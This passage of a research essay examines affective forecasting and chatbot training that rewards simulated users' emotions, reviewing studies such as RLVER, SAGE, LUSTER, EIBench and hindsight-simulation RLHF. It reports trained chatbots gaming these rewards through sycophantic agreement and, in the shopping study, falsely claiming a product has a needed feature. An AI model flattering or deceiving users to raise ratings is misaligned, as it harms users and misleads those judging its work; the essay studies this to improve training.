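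Better evidence of optimism comes from two 2024 studies of GPT-4. In *The Futures Too Bright* (2024), Liu and Kirshner found that GPT-4 was markedly optimistic about what would happen to individual people, and less so when they presented the same data as being about something other than people. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024), Sicilia, Kim and colleagues had models predict how unfinished conversations would end, and GPT-4 tended to underestimate the chance of conflict, such as a personal attack in an online discussion. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so both results are weak evidence about the models that simulate users today.

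### Copying human biases and exaggerating them

Language models reproduce some human biases, and whether they do seems to depend on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave 12 models classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, newer and larger models gave more humanlike irrational answers. Claude 3 Opus gave such answers to four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer and larger models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly.

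Predicting feelings could be a question about preferences or about beliefs, depending on the wording. "How would you feel if you lost your job?" sounds like a question about preferences, while "What will this person report a month after losing her job?" is a question about beliefs. If the pattern Bini and colleagues found carries over to feelings, which they didn't ask about, the first wording should produce more human-like errors than the second.

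One of their experiments does resemble durability bias. Each model saw 40 values of a randomly varying number and predicted the next ones. A fixed share of any deviation from the average carried over to the next step. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated that share, as people do. If the true share is 50 percent, a deviation of 10 points shrinks to 1.25 after three steps, but someone who believes the share is 80 percent expects 5.1 points to remain. Larger models came closer to the true share. So some models expect disturbances to last too long even when they are given the data, though a series of numbers is much simpler than someone's recovery from a disappointment.

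Asking a model to imitate human bias can produce far too much of it. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make decisions in a chat, such as whether to stay in a teaching job or take another. They measured status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Then they gave models each person's demographic details and earlier chat, and had them make the same decisions. One version of the instructions only told the model that it was taking part in a study, while another told it to be highly susceptible to biases. These are the sizes of the bias for people and GPT-4.1 after a simple chat, on a scale where 0 means no bias and the maximum is about 3.1:

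| Decision | People | GPT-4.1, minimal instruction | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Choosing an investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Choosing a job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

When told to be biased, the model showed a very large bias even about investments, where people had shown almost none. Pilli and Nallur conclude that models with the milder instructions reproduced human biases faithfully. GPT-4.1 did show a bias in exactly the decisions where people did, but on the choice of job its bias was about six times as large as theirs, even though it had not been told to be biased.

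The newer GPT-5 matched people less well than GPT-4.1 in this study, and *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), Pilli and Nallur's companion study of 1,648 people, found the same for the GPT-4 and GPT-5 families. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) cites replications by Cui and colleagues that also found exaggerated effects. Models reproduced the main results of psychology and management experiments, but with consistently larger effects than in people.

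Models may also copy the findings of research they have just read. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT read papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, before making its own choices. It weighted losses 1.52 times as heavily as gains after one paper and 1.08 times after another, roughly following what each paper reported about people. It imitated a study of fewer than 50 people about as strongly as one of more than 10,000. Warning a simulator about the impact bias might therefore increase the bias in its predictions.

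### Predictions checked against people's own reports

A few studies compare models' predictions with what people reported about themselves, and the largest published ones concern life satisfaction. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict how 64,000 people in 64 countries rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, based on a profile of each person. The models' average errors were between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical formula. The formula had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to answers from the same survey, which the models had not seen.

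The pattern of the errors is more informative about folk theories. The models correctly predicted that unemployed people and people in poor health would be less satisfied, but they exaggerated both effects. They also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people felt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models follow how people talk about these factors. For instance, people often describe education as a mark of success, but it has little relation to satisfaction after accounting for income and health.

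The exaggerated effect of poor health resembles the mistake healthy people make about dialysis, and focalism would produce the same pattern. But the study compares people with and without jobs, or in better and worse health, at one point in time. It doesn't follow anyone through the loss of a job, so it can't distinguish overestimating how bad people feel in the first week from overestimating how long they feel bad.

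The four models were small or old even when the study came out. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 93,901 people from the same survey programme. Its main finding is that the models' predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did, but largely preserved the differences between social and economic groups. A good forecaster's predictions should vary somewhat less than the real answers, because two people with identical profiles can differ in satisfaction for reasons that no profile contains. But a simulator that has to react like one particular user needs some of that missing variation.

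Models can also predict emotion where there is little. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a language model predicted a customer's next emotional state from the preceding turns of a service conversation, a task similar to the simulator's in emotion-reward training. About half of the true labels were neutral. Without any training examples, the model predicted non-neutral states far more often than systems trained on such conversations did. People make a similar mistake when they forget how much of life is uneventful.

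The study closest to a forecast of experienced feeling used short texts by American service workers, who described and rated their feelings. The task was to predict how each person's ratings would change by their next entry. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. The team first tried prompting a language model with a person's earlier entries. The model's predictions of changes in pleasantness correlated with the actual changes at 0.47 at most, while a formula that used only the previous rating reached 0.52.

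The formula works because feelings tend to return to their usual level. Someone who feels unusually bad today will probably feel better at the next entry, whatever they wrote. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best result, 0.63, with a small network that used recent ratings and ignored the text. Language models were good at a different task, judging from a text how its writer felt at the time. The team's final system for that task used GPT-5 and reached 0.67 for pleasantness. In early tests, though, the models tended to choose ratings that were too strong, so the team told them to pick the weakest rating the text supported.

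A language model can estimate a present feeling fairly well and still predict poorly how it will change. This fits the idea that models, like people, give too little weight to how feelings fade. But the study doesn't establish durability bias, because the entries followed no particular event, the results don't show whether the models overestimated how long feelings would last, and the workers never predicted their own feelings.

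### The missing test

No published study seems to have compared people's and models' forecasts of feelings about the same event with the feelings those people reported weeks later. The closest is *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), in which Albers, de Groot and colleagues compared models, human raters and real users in four programmes on quitting smoking or improving well-being. The models and raters predicted outcomes such as how much effort a user would put into an activity. Models did about as well as the human raters, but neither matched what real data could provide. The same design would make the missing comparison if it measured feelings instead of effort and added a defined event and a long enough delay.

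Researchers could recruit people who are waiting for an uncertain outcome on a known date, such as an exam result or a decision on a job. Each person would predict how they will feel a day, a week, a month and three months later, for each possible outcome. A model would predict the same feelings from a description of the person and the event, without seeing the person's forecast. Human raters would also make these predictions from the same description, because they are the people a simulator would replace. After the event, the participants would report their feelings at each of the four times.

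Every forecast and report should use the same questions, with separate questions about feelings toward the event, how often the person thinks about it, and general mood. This avoids the mismatch that Levine and colleagues criticised.

The events also have to be new. Models were probably trained on text about the tenure and football fan studies, and could repeat the published results without being able to predict anything. The prompts shouldn't mention research on forecasting either, since models tend to copy the findings they are shown. Researchers could also vary whether the model rates outcomes one at a time or together, and whether it predicts its own feelings or the participant's.

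Average forecasts and reports would show whether people and models overestimate by similar amounts, and whether the overestimates grow over time. To find out whose view the model has learned, researchers could fit

m = a + b · h + c · e

where m is the model's prediction for a person, h is that person's own forecast and e is the feeling they later report. If the model has learned a folk theory, m should follow h, so b would be large and c close to zero. If it has learned the record of what people felt, c would be the larger number. Suppose a woman expects her distress a month after a rejection to be 8 out of 10, and it turns out to be 3. A model with a folk theory would predict something near 8, and one that had learned the record would predict something near 3.

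Correlating people's errors (h − e) with the model's errors (m − e) would be simpler but could mislead, because both subtract the same report. If someone happens to be in a good mood on the day she reports, her own forecast and the model's both look too gloomy. Random moods would therefore create a correlation even if the model shared none of her mistakes. They also make c in the formula above look smaller than it is. Asking each person several times around each date and averaging the answers would reduce both problems.

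A study of about 200 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the model's errors and people's errors if the average difference were 0.2 times the standard deviation of those differences. Studies of this size are common in psychology, and the model's forecasts would cost very little. The main expense would be keeping people in the study for three months.

Researchers could start with existing data from Moeck and colleagues, which include a week of people's forecasts and later reports of their feelings. A model could predict each person's feelings on the same days from their earlier reports. This would show whether the model, like people, expects too much negative feeling in the week ahead, but not whether it overestimates how long people feel bad after a serious disappointment.

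## What do systems learn when a simulated user's emotion is the reward?

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using that recognition as the basic reward for more intelligent machines. He also wanted machines to predict people's future happiness and treat these affective forecasts as rewards. He warned against reducing everyone's happiness to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that any superintelligence would have a recogniser that was better than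 human eyes and that no picture would fool. He added that he had already revised the proposal in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness.

Recognising smiles more accurately solves only part of the problem. Photographs of smiles don't determine what counts as a smile in cases unlike any of them, and even a perfect recogniser would reward every way of producing a smile, including ways that leave nobody better off. Chatbot trainers now face a milder version of this problem when they use a language model to simulate the user instead of a camera to watch a real one.

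### Inside Tencent's simulated user

RLVER, which Tencent published in July 2025, builds its simulated users in two steps. A language model first invents a persona from a personality trait and three sample remarks. It then writes a background story around a topic, such as how to break up with a partner, and a hidden intention, which is what the user wants from the conversation but won't say openly. Wang and colleagues used eight hidden intentions across 500 training scenarios. In 58 scenarios the user wants advice that will help, in 57 they want sincere praise, and in 66 they believe they did nothing wrong and want the chatbot to agree.

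The background story also lists in advance which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's emotion. After each reply, the simulator, DeepSeek-V3, infers what the chatbot meant, whether that fits the hidden intention, and what the user thinks and feels about the reply. It then raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points. A user whose score reaches 100 says thank you and leaves. The conversation also ends if the user becomes very unhappy or after ten turns.

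The simulator's instructions define "emotion" as how much the user enjoys the current conversation and is engaged in it. A final score of 90 (a reward of 0.9) means that the simulated user liked the conversation. It doesn't measure anything about the break-up or the next morning. In the 66 scenarios where the user wants to hear that they are blameless, agreeing with them raises the score even if they are at fault.

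Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They ran each algorithm twice, once with the chatbot writing out its reasoning before every reply and once without. They tested the resulting models on 100 new support scenarios and on everyday chit-chat. A conversation counted as a failure if the simulated user's emotion score ended below 10.

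| Version | Support score | Support failures | Chit-chat score | Chit-chat failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |

In support conversations, the best version nearly matched the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 79.9. In chit-chat it remained well behind, scoring 62.1 to GPT-4o's 80.9. Its score on a standard mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

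The chatbot increased its reward mostly through praise and empathy. The best version's use of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy rose about eightfold. Advice stayed rare in every version, although half of the training scenarios involve a user who wants advice, an analysis of the problem or help with self-reflection. Wang and colleagues regard advice and analysis as easy shortcuts that the reward discourages, and they note that the little advice the best version gave began to raise the user's emotion instead of lowering it. A less flattering explanation is that a simulated user can't try the advice and come back, so the reward can include the user's hope that the advice will work but not any benefit from following it.

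The scores also depend on which user is simulated. Wang and colleagues built a stricter user, who reveals less and warms only to replies that meet the hidden intention. With this user, the best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A chatbot trained with the strict user from the start scored lower with both users, at 66.4 with the ordinary one and 44.7 with the strict one. They suspect that a strict user gives a weak chatbot too little positive feedback to learn from.

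### Who checked the simulator?

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can compare the chatbot's answer with a known correct one. RLVER's rewards are verifiable only in the weaker sense that anyone can inspect the simulator's reasoning. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no single reply is correct. In principle, researchers could check the emotion score against a real user's report of how they feel, but RLVER has only simulated users.

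Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the simulator, called SAGE, at Tencent and present the evidence for it in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. They report a correlation of 0.82 between its emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships, such as a counsellor's with a client. DeepSeek-V3 did the rating in place of a client. It read the simulated user's inner thoughts, which it had also produced, and rated how well they matched 12 statements from the questionnaire. A second correlation, of 0.79 with qualities such as attentiveness, relies on the same judge, so both figures mainly show that the model is consistent with itself.

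In one check involving people, four annotators read 100 conversations up to a certain point and judged whether the user's emotion should now rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3 percent of the time and with each other 78.5 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the simulator gets the direction right, at least as readers see it. The check doesn't test the size of the change. A simulator that adds eight points for a compliment worth two would pass, and so would one that fails to account for how soon the pleasure fades.

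Zhang and colleagues also had four models play the user and found that the models ranked ten chatbots similarly, with correlations of at least 0.84. The rankings are therefore less likely to be a quirk of DeepSeek-V3. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about feelings, and agreement between them wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

SAGE serves both for training RLVER and for testing it. The test scenarios were new, but the same model with the same instructions reacted to the replies, so a chatbot that had learned the simulator's tastes would do well on both. A better test is to change the audience, which Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, did at Alibaba. They trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with RLVER's kind of reward and then gave it to other judges:

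| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE (0 to 100) | 53.9 | 72.0 |
| EIBench, all scenarios (−100 to +100) | −22.4 | −9.8 |
| EIBench, support scenarios only | −43.3 | −34.3 |
| Human readers (0 to 4) | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The trained chatbot still scored below zero with EIBench's support seekers, meaning that these simulated users ended up worse off than at the start, even though it had been trained to give support. Human ratings were more encouraging. Three annotators rated conversations from 100 scenarios without knowing which system had produced them, and they saw a clear improvement. The training therefore probably taught the chatbot something that people recognise as good support, along with something that suits SAGE in particular. However, the annotators were rating support given to simulated users, not to themselves.

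A SAGE score means little by itself, and only comparisons within one study are safe. Wei and colleagues measured 53.9 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, while *EIBench* reports 16.3 for the same model on the same benchmark. This gap is about twice the improvement from training.

In one conversation that Wei and colleagues print, the simulated user, a 23-year-old illustrator, complains that her partner belittles her work. The chatbot trained with RLVER's reward joins in her hostility towards him, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10, which penalises the reply. Her hidden intention was to have her work recognised and to reflect on the relationship. A user whose script called for agreement might have rewarded the same reply. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a study of how people perceive flattery by AI, raises the possibility that the same qualities make a chatbot seem warm and understanding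 and make it sycophantic. If so, a reward for the user's enjoyment will encourage sycophancy along with warmth.

### Comparing replies at the same moment

Some users are easier to please than others, so an absolute score partly reflects the user rather than the reply. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, avoid this by comparing replies with each other. Their system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a hotel. At each turn it drafts several replies, and a simulated user responds to each with text and one of seven emotions, which are scored as +1, 0 or −1. The reward for a reply is its emotion score minus the average over all drafts, divided by the standard deviation. If four drafts score +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the first draft earns about +1.4.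 Subtracting the average cancels the error if the simulator makes every user one step too gloomy, as long as the emotions stay within the scale, but it doesn't remove errors that favour one draft over another.

The simulator registers the emotion in the user's very next message, before the user could discover that a detail was wrong. Outcome errors can therefore pass unseen. Feng and colleagues tested the effect by training versions with different rewards and running 3,000 simulated conversations with each. The last column gives the rate at which replies left out details or invented them:

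| Training | Tasks completed | Average emotion (−1 to +1) | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human operators | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| The same, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels, then emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels, then success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels, then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding emotion alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. The drop in completed tasks is about four times the standard error for samples of this size, so the choice of test conversations can't easily explain it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when its information is incomplete or made up. Adding a reward for task success removed the problem and lowered average emotion by only about 0.05 points. But when they repeated the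 experiment with a different language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.2 to 49.8 percent.

That remedy works for a booking system because a program can check whether the hotel fits the user's requirements, and that check doesn't depend on feelings. When someone asks for help with a lonely evening or a quarrel, there is often nothing comparable to check, so a trainer who wants to balance the emotion score has to find another measure.

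Feng and colleagues also tested the system with crowdworkers, who completed an assigned booking task and then rated their own feelings from 1 to 5. The version trained with both rewards averaged 4.22 over 99 conversations, and the version without any emotion training averaged 4.05 over 98. Feng and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage only over an older system, which averaged 3.86. These ratings are better evidence than a simulator's score because they record feelings people experienced, but they cover only the conversation, since the workers were paid to make a pretend booking and never stayed in the hotel. The workers didn't try the version trained on emotion alone, so the study doesn't show whether real people would also have been happier with worse help.

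### Credit for each turn

Rewarding only the end of a conversation creates a different difficulty. If a chatbot makes one clumsy remark and seven good ones, the final score doesn't identify the clumsy one. *EIBench* describes a training method that uses the simulator's running record to find it. The gain from a turn is the average improvement in the user's two scores, for how upset they are and how willing they are to engage (both from 0 to 100), divided by 100. The training signal for that turn is then

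credit = (outcome of this conversation compared with others) + 15 · (gain from this turn − average gain per turn)

Suppose a conversation has three turns with gains of +0.10, −0.05 and +0.01. The average is 0.02, so the second term is +1.2 for the first turn, −1.05 for the second and −0.15 for the third. Because these add up to zero, the second term only redistributes credit among the turns, and the conversation as a whole is still judged by how it ended.

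There is a good reason to look at changes in emotion rather than levels. *MICA* (2026), which trains emotional-support chatbots on a similar signal, points out that an absolute score reflects both the quality of a reply and everything that came before it, so a poor reply to a contented user can score higher than a good reply to a desperate one.

Training with turn-by-turn credit raised Qwen3-8B's score on EIBench from −22.4 to +22.4 when Qwen3-Max played the user. The score reached only −4.9 without that credit, and +10.0 with it but without subtracting the average. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, played the user, the trained chatbot scored +16.6, so most of the improvement carried over. The drop was largest in scenarios that depend on warmth, where two simulators can most easily react differently to the same reply.

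The simulators also rank themselves higher than other judges do. In a comparison of 15 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came tenth when Qwen3-Max played the user and second when it played the user itself. Qwen3-Max came third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People also compared the models by talking to two unnamed ones and picking the one that handled the scenario better. In more than 4,000 of these comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came ninth and Qwen3-Max eighth. With each simulator's own model left out, the people's ranking correlated with the simulators' at 0.82 and 0.70. The main disagreement was over Google's Gemini models, which people ranked first and second. Sampled conversations suggest that people liked the way Gemini took the user's side, with phrases about working things out together, and that this counted for less in the simulators' rankings.

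Unlike RLVER, EIBench separately scores the user's willingness to engage, and it covers more kinds of situations. In one kind, called Defense, the user pressures the chatbot, which should hold a boundary while calming them down. All 15 models scored below zero there when Qwen3-Max simulated the user. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −21.4 to +0.2. But the score measures only the user's emotion and willingness to engage, not whether the chatbot held the boundary. A chatbot that gave in politely might therefore score as well as one that refused kindly, unless the simulated user's instructions prevent it.

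### What a final score leaves out

None of these rewards measures how long a feeling lasts. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister and starts a conversation with an emotion score of 40. One chatbot agrees that her sister is impossible. Ruth's score rises to 90, but the comfort wears off after four hours. Another chatbot persuades her to phone her sister. She dreads the call and ends the conversation at 70, but the call goes well and she stays at that level for two days. RLVER's reward would be 0.9 for the first conversation and 0.7 for the second. Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up feelings over time, which would give the first conversation 50 · 4 = 200 point-hours above her starting level and the second 30 · 48 = 1,440.

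A trainer who treats the final score as a measure of benefit assumes that all feelings last equally long. The rater who gave the concert and the novel five days of pleasure each made the same mistake, which can put two answers in the wrong order even if the simulator judges every moment correctly. Comparing replies at the same moment doesn't help, because the comparison stops at the user's next message. Assigning credit to single turns gives more detail about the conversation but still leaves out how the user feels afterward.

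A designer could have the simulator skip ahead two days and report how Ruth feels. That report would be an affective forecast, and the model may have learned from people's writing to overestimate how long feelings last. Checking the forecast would require asking real users how they feel days or weeks after their conversations.

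## What happens when people rate advice before they know how it turned out?

Real users could report how advice turned out, but only after a wait, and giving people bad advice on purpose to collect their complaints would be unethical. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what happened after each conversation, then showed the rater that outcome before asking for a rating. Raters give a hindsight rating after learning the real or simulated consequences, and an immediate rating at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows the consequences.

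### A shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser

The chatbots in the study advise people on products in an online shop, on restaurants, or on online courses. Each conversation covers three options, each with a price and eight features. For example, one feature of an Italian restaurant might be whether it makes its own pasta, though this information is sometimes missing from the listing. The chatbot sees the full listing, while the customer sees at most the prices. The customer also has one requirement that the option must meet.

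True utility, Liang and colleagues' name for the measure of benefit described earlier, ranges from −1 for a purchase without the required feature to 1 for the cheapest suitable option, with 0 for buying nothing. In one conversation, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while option B costs $1,010 and its listing gives no resolution. Buying C is worth 1, A is worth 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and B is worth −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K resolution, but then recommended B as the cheapest 8K television, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

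A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and gave the ratings used for training. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop whose service it rated more satisfying. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons in each setting.

They trained two small chatbots, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in two ways. One was the usual RLHF procedure, with PPO as the learning algorithm. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred conversations more likely and the rejected ones less likely. These are the results for Llama 2 7B in the shop:

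| Training | Simulated satisfaction (−1 to +1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something without the one feature they needed, since only those purchases have negative utility. The customers were still almost perfectly satisfied. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The same happened with restaurants and courses.

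PPO did more damage than DPO when the ratings were immediate. A likely reason is that PPO keeps testing new replies against the reward model, which gives the chatbot more chances to find replies that the reward model overrates.

Hindsight training worked much better, but its average score of 0.18 is only slightly more than a customer gets by leaving without buying anything. The average could never reach 1, because in some conversations none of the options has the required feature.

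Liang and colleagues also gave the trained chatbots general tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of questions about made-up facts, Llama 3 8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. Learning not to invent product features did little to reduce sycophancy. A measure of how far the chatbot's answers shifted with the user's preferences was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight ratings.

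### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited online, one trained with DPO on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people talked to each version. Participants received a requirement for the product, chose which questions to ask, and read replies that the chatbot had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues used that choice to measure regret.

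| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so a company comparing them on immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference or might have picked the worse one. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had no detectable relation to how well they had done (p = 0.47), while first ratings of the other chatbot were clearly related to how well people had done (p = 0.0005).

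The ten people in each group read replies from the same prepared set, so the study is closer to comparing ten pairs of scripts than 200 independent conversations. But the hindsight-trained chatbot consistently did better across the scenarios, and the differences were large.

In another study, Liang and colleagues checked whether their simulated customer chose like a person. Thirty people compared the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority picked the same shop as the language model. With only ten scenarios, the result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70 percent.

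### Why an imperfect simulation can still help

An immediate rating depends on what the user believes when the conversation ends, and the chatbot has just influenced those beliefs. A hindsight rating depends on what the simulator says happened. In simplified form, the two values are

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) · U(s)

where s is a way the world might be, such as a laptop with or without fast charging, and U(s) is the benefit to the user in that case. The user gives s the probability b(s) after talking to the chatbot, and the simulator gives it the probability p(s). The chatbot can change b by what it tells the user. It can't change p if the engineers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

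Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot about a laptop without fast charging. Buying it would be worth +1 to her if it had fast charging and −1 if it didn't. If the chatbot tells the truth, she doesn't buy it and her value is 0. If the chatbot claims that the laptop has fast charging and she is 95 percent sure this is true, her foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9, so immediate ratings reward the lie. Now suppose a simulator generates what happens after she buys the laptop, and it gets the charging wrong one time in five. The hindsight value of the lie is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the truth. The lie would have a higher hindsight value than the truth only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

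Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large simulator with the small model they were training, which predicts outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

Random errors in the simulator are therefore fairly harmless, but errors that always favour the same thing are not. If the simulator reported that every laptop of a certain brand worked perfectly, the chatbot could learn to steer people towards that brand without needing to influence the simulator.

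The rater also has to see enough of what happened. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The customer then learned that A had adjustable racks but not that B had them for $180 less, and so had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. When they revealed full information about all the options, ratings and utility moved closer together, but real customers seldom learn that much about products they didn't buy.

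They also prove that ratings approach the ideal as raters see further into the future. If a rater sees N steps of consequences, the steps that remain hidden can change the difference between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible values of a single step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a day with a value between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the limit falls from 9 with no days of hindsight to about 0.4 with thirty. If γ is 0.99, it falls only from 99 to 73, so a month of hindsight guarantees little about a laptop that Ruth will use for two years.

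The proof assumes that raters judge the value of each consequence correctly, apart from random noise. Hindsight can correct a wrong prediction about what will happen, because the rater learns what did happen. But a rater who misjudges how an outcome feels will still misjudge it after learning that the outcome occurred.

### Knowing the outcome without living with it

The 200 shoppers judged their long-term satisfaction with televisions and dishwashers they had chosen but never owned, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes. Their hindsight ratings are therefore also affective forecasts, made with better information. True utility doesn't include feelings, so it can't be used to check whether these forecasts were right.

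This could matter when people get used to a drawback, as Ruth did in the earlier example when she started charging her laptop overnight. A rater who learns that the laptop has no fast charging may picture her waiting by a socket every day and rate the advice too low. A chatbot trained on many such ratings would learn to recommend features that people could happily do without.

The problem is worse for personal advice, where much of the outcome is a feeling. If a simulation shows that Ruth showed her sister a frank letter and upset her, the rater still has to guess how upset she was and for how long. If the simulation also included the sister's later feelings, that would still be an affective forecast, made by the language model instead of the rater.

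### Do people expect honesty to hurt more than it does?

Forecasts of hurt matter particularly for frank advice, because a rater who expects criticism to hurt far more than it does may prefer an empty compliment. *You can handle the truth* (Levine and Cohen, 2018) provides the best evidence that people make this mistake. (Emma Levine is not the Levine who disputed the size of the impact bias.) Levine and Cohen randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind, or just to be conscious of how they communicated, in every conversation for three days. Other people only imagined doing this and predicted how it would go.

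The forecasters expected honesty to be less enjoyable than kindness or ordinary conversation, and to make them feel less connected to others. The people who were actually honest enjoyed it far more than the forecasters expected. They felt at least as connected to others as those in the other two groups, and they reported more long-term well-being and better relationships than those who had only paid attention to how they communicated. Levine and Cohen also had people hold specific honest conversations of a kind they usually avoid, and these people reported more meaning in their lives a week later.

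People who try to be honest for three days still choose what to bring up and how to say it, so the result concerns a kind of honesty that is probably more tactful than a blunt reply from a chatbot. Most of the forecasts also concerned the speaker's own experience, while someone who rates a chatbot has to predict the listener's. But Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) note in *Just Letting You Know* that the friends and partners who listened in Levine and Cohen's experiments found the conversations more enjoyable and meaningful than the speakers had predicted.

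In a pilot study by Abi-Esber and colleagues, a survey administrator with food or lipstick on their face approached people, and only 2.6 percent mentioned it. In the team's five experiments with 1,984 people, those who could give useful criticism consistently underestimated how much the other person wanted it. One experiment paired friends who gave each other real feedback. Another was a public-speaking contest with money at stake, in which speakers improved less when they received less criticism.

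People's main mistake in these experiments was underestimating how much the other person would value the criticism. In the earlier example of Ruth's job application, criticism helped her by 4 and hurt her by 2. A rater who judges the hurt correctly but expects the criticism to help by only 1 would value it at −1 and still prefer the empty compliment. Correcting people's forecasts of hurt might therefore fix only part of the problem.

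Confrontations show a similar pattern. In *Surprisingly Good Talk*, Dungan and Epley (2024) compared the reactions people expect when they raise a problem with someone to the reactions they get. In the first experiment, 114 people described a time when someone had confronted them for doing something wrong, such as eating a roommate's food, and reported how they had responded. Another 114 people each read one of these descriptions, imagined doing the confronting, and predicted the response. Since people may remember confrontations selectively, Dungan and Epley also studied imagined, simulated and real ones, including some between roommates and romantic partners. In all of them, people expected worse reactions than they got.

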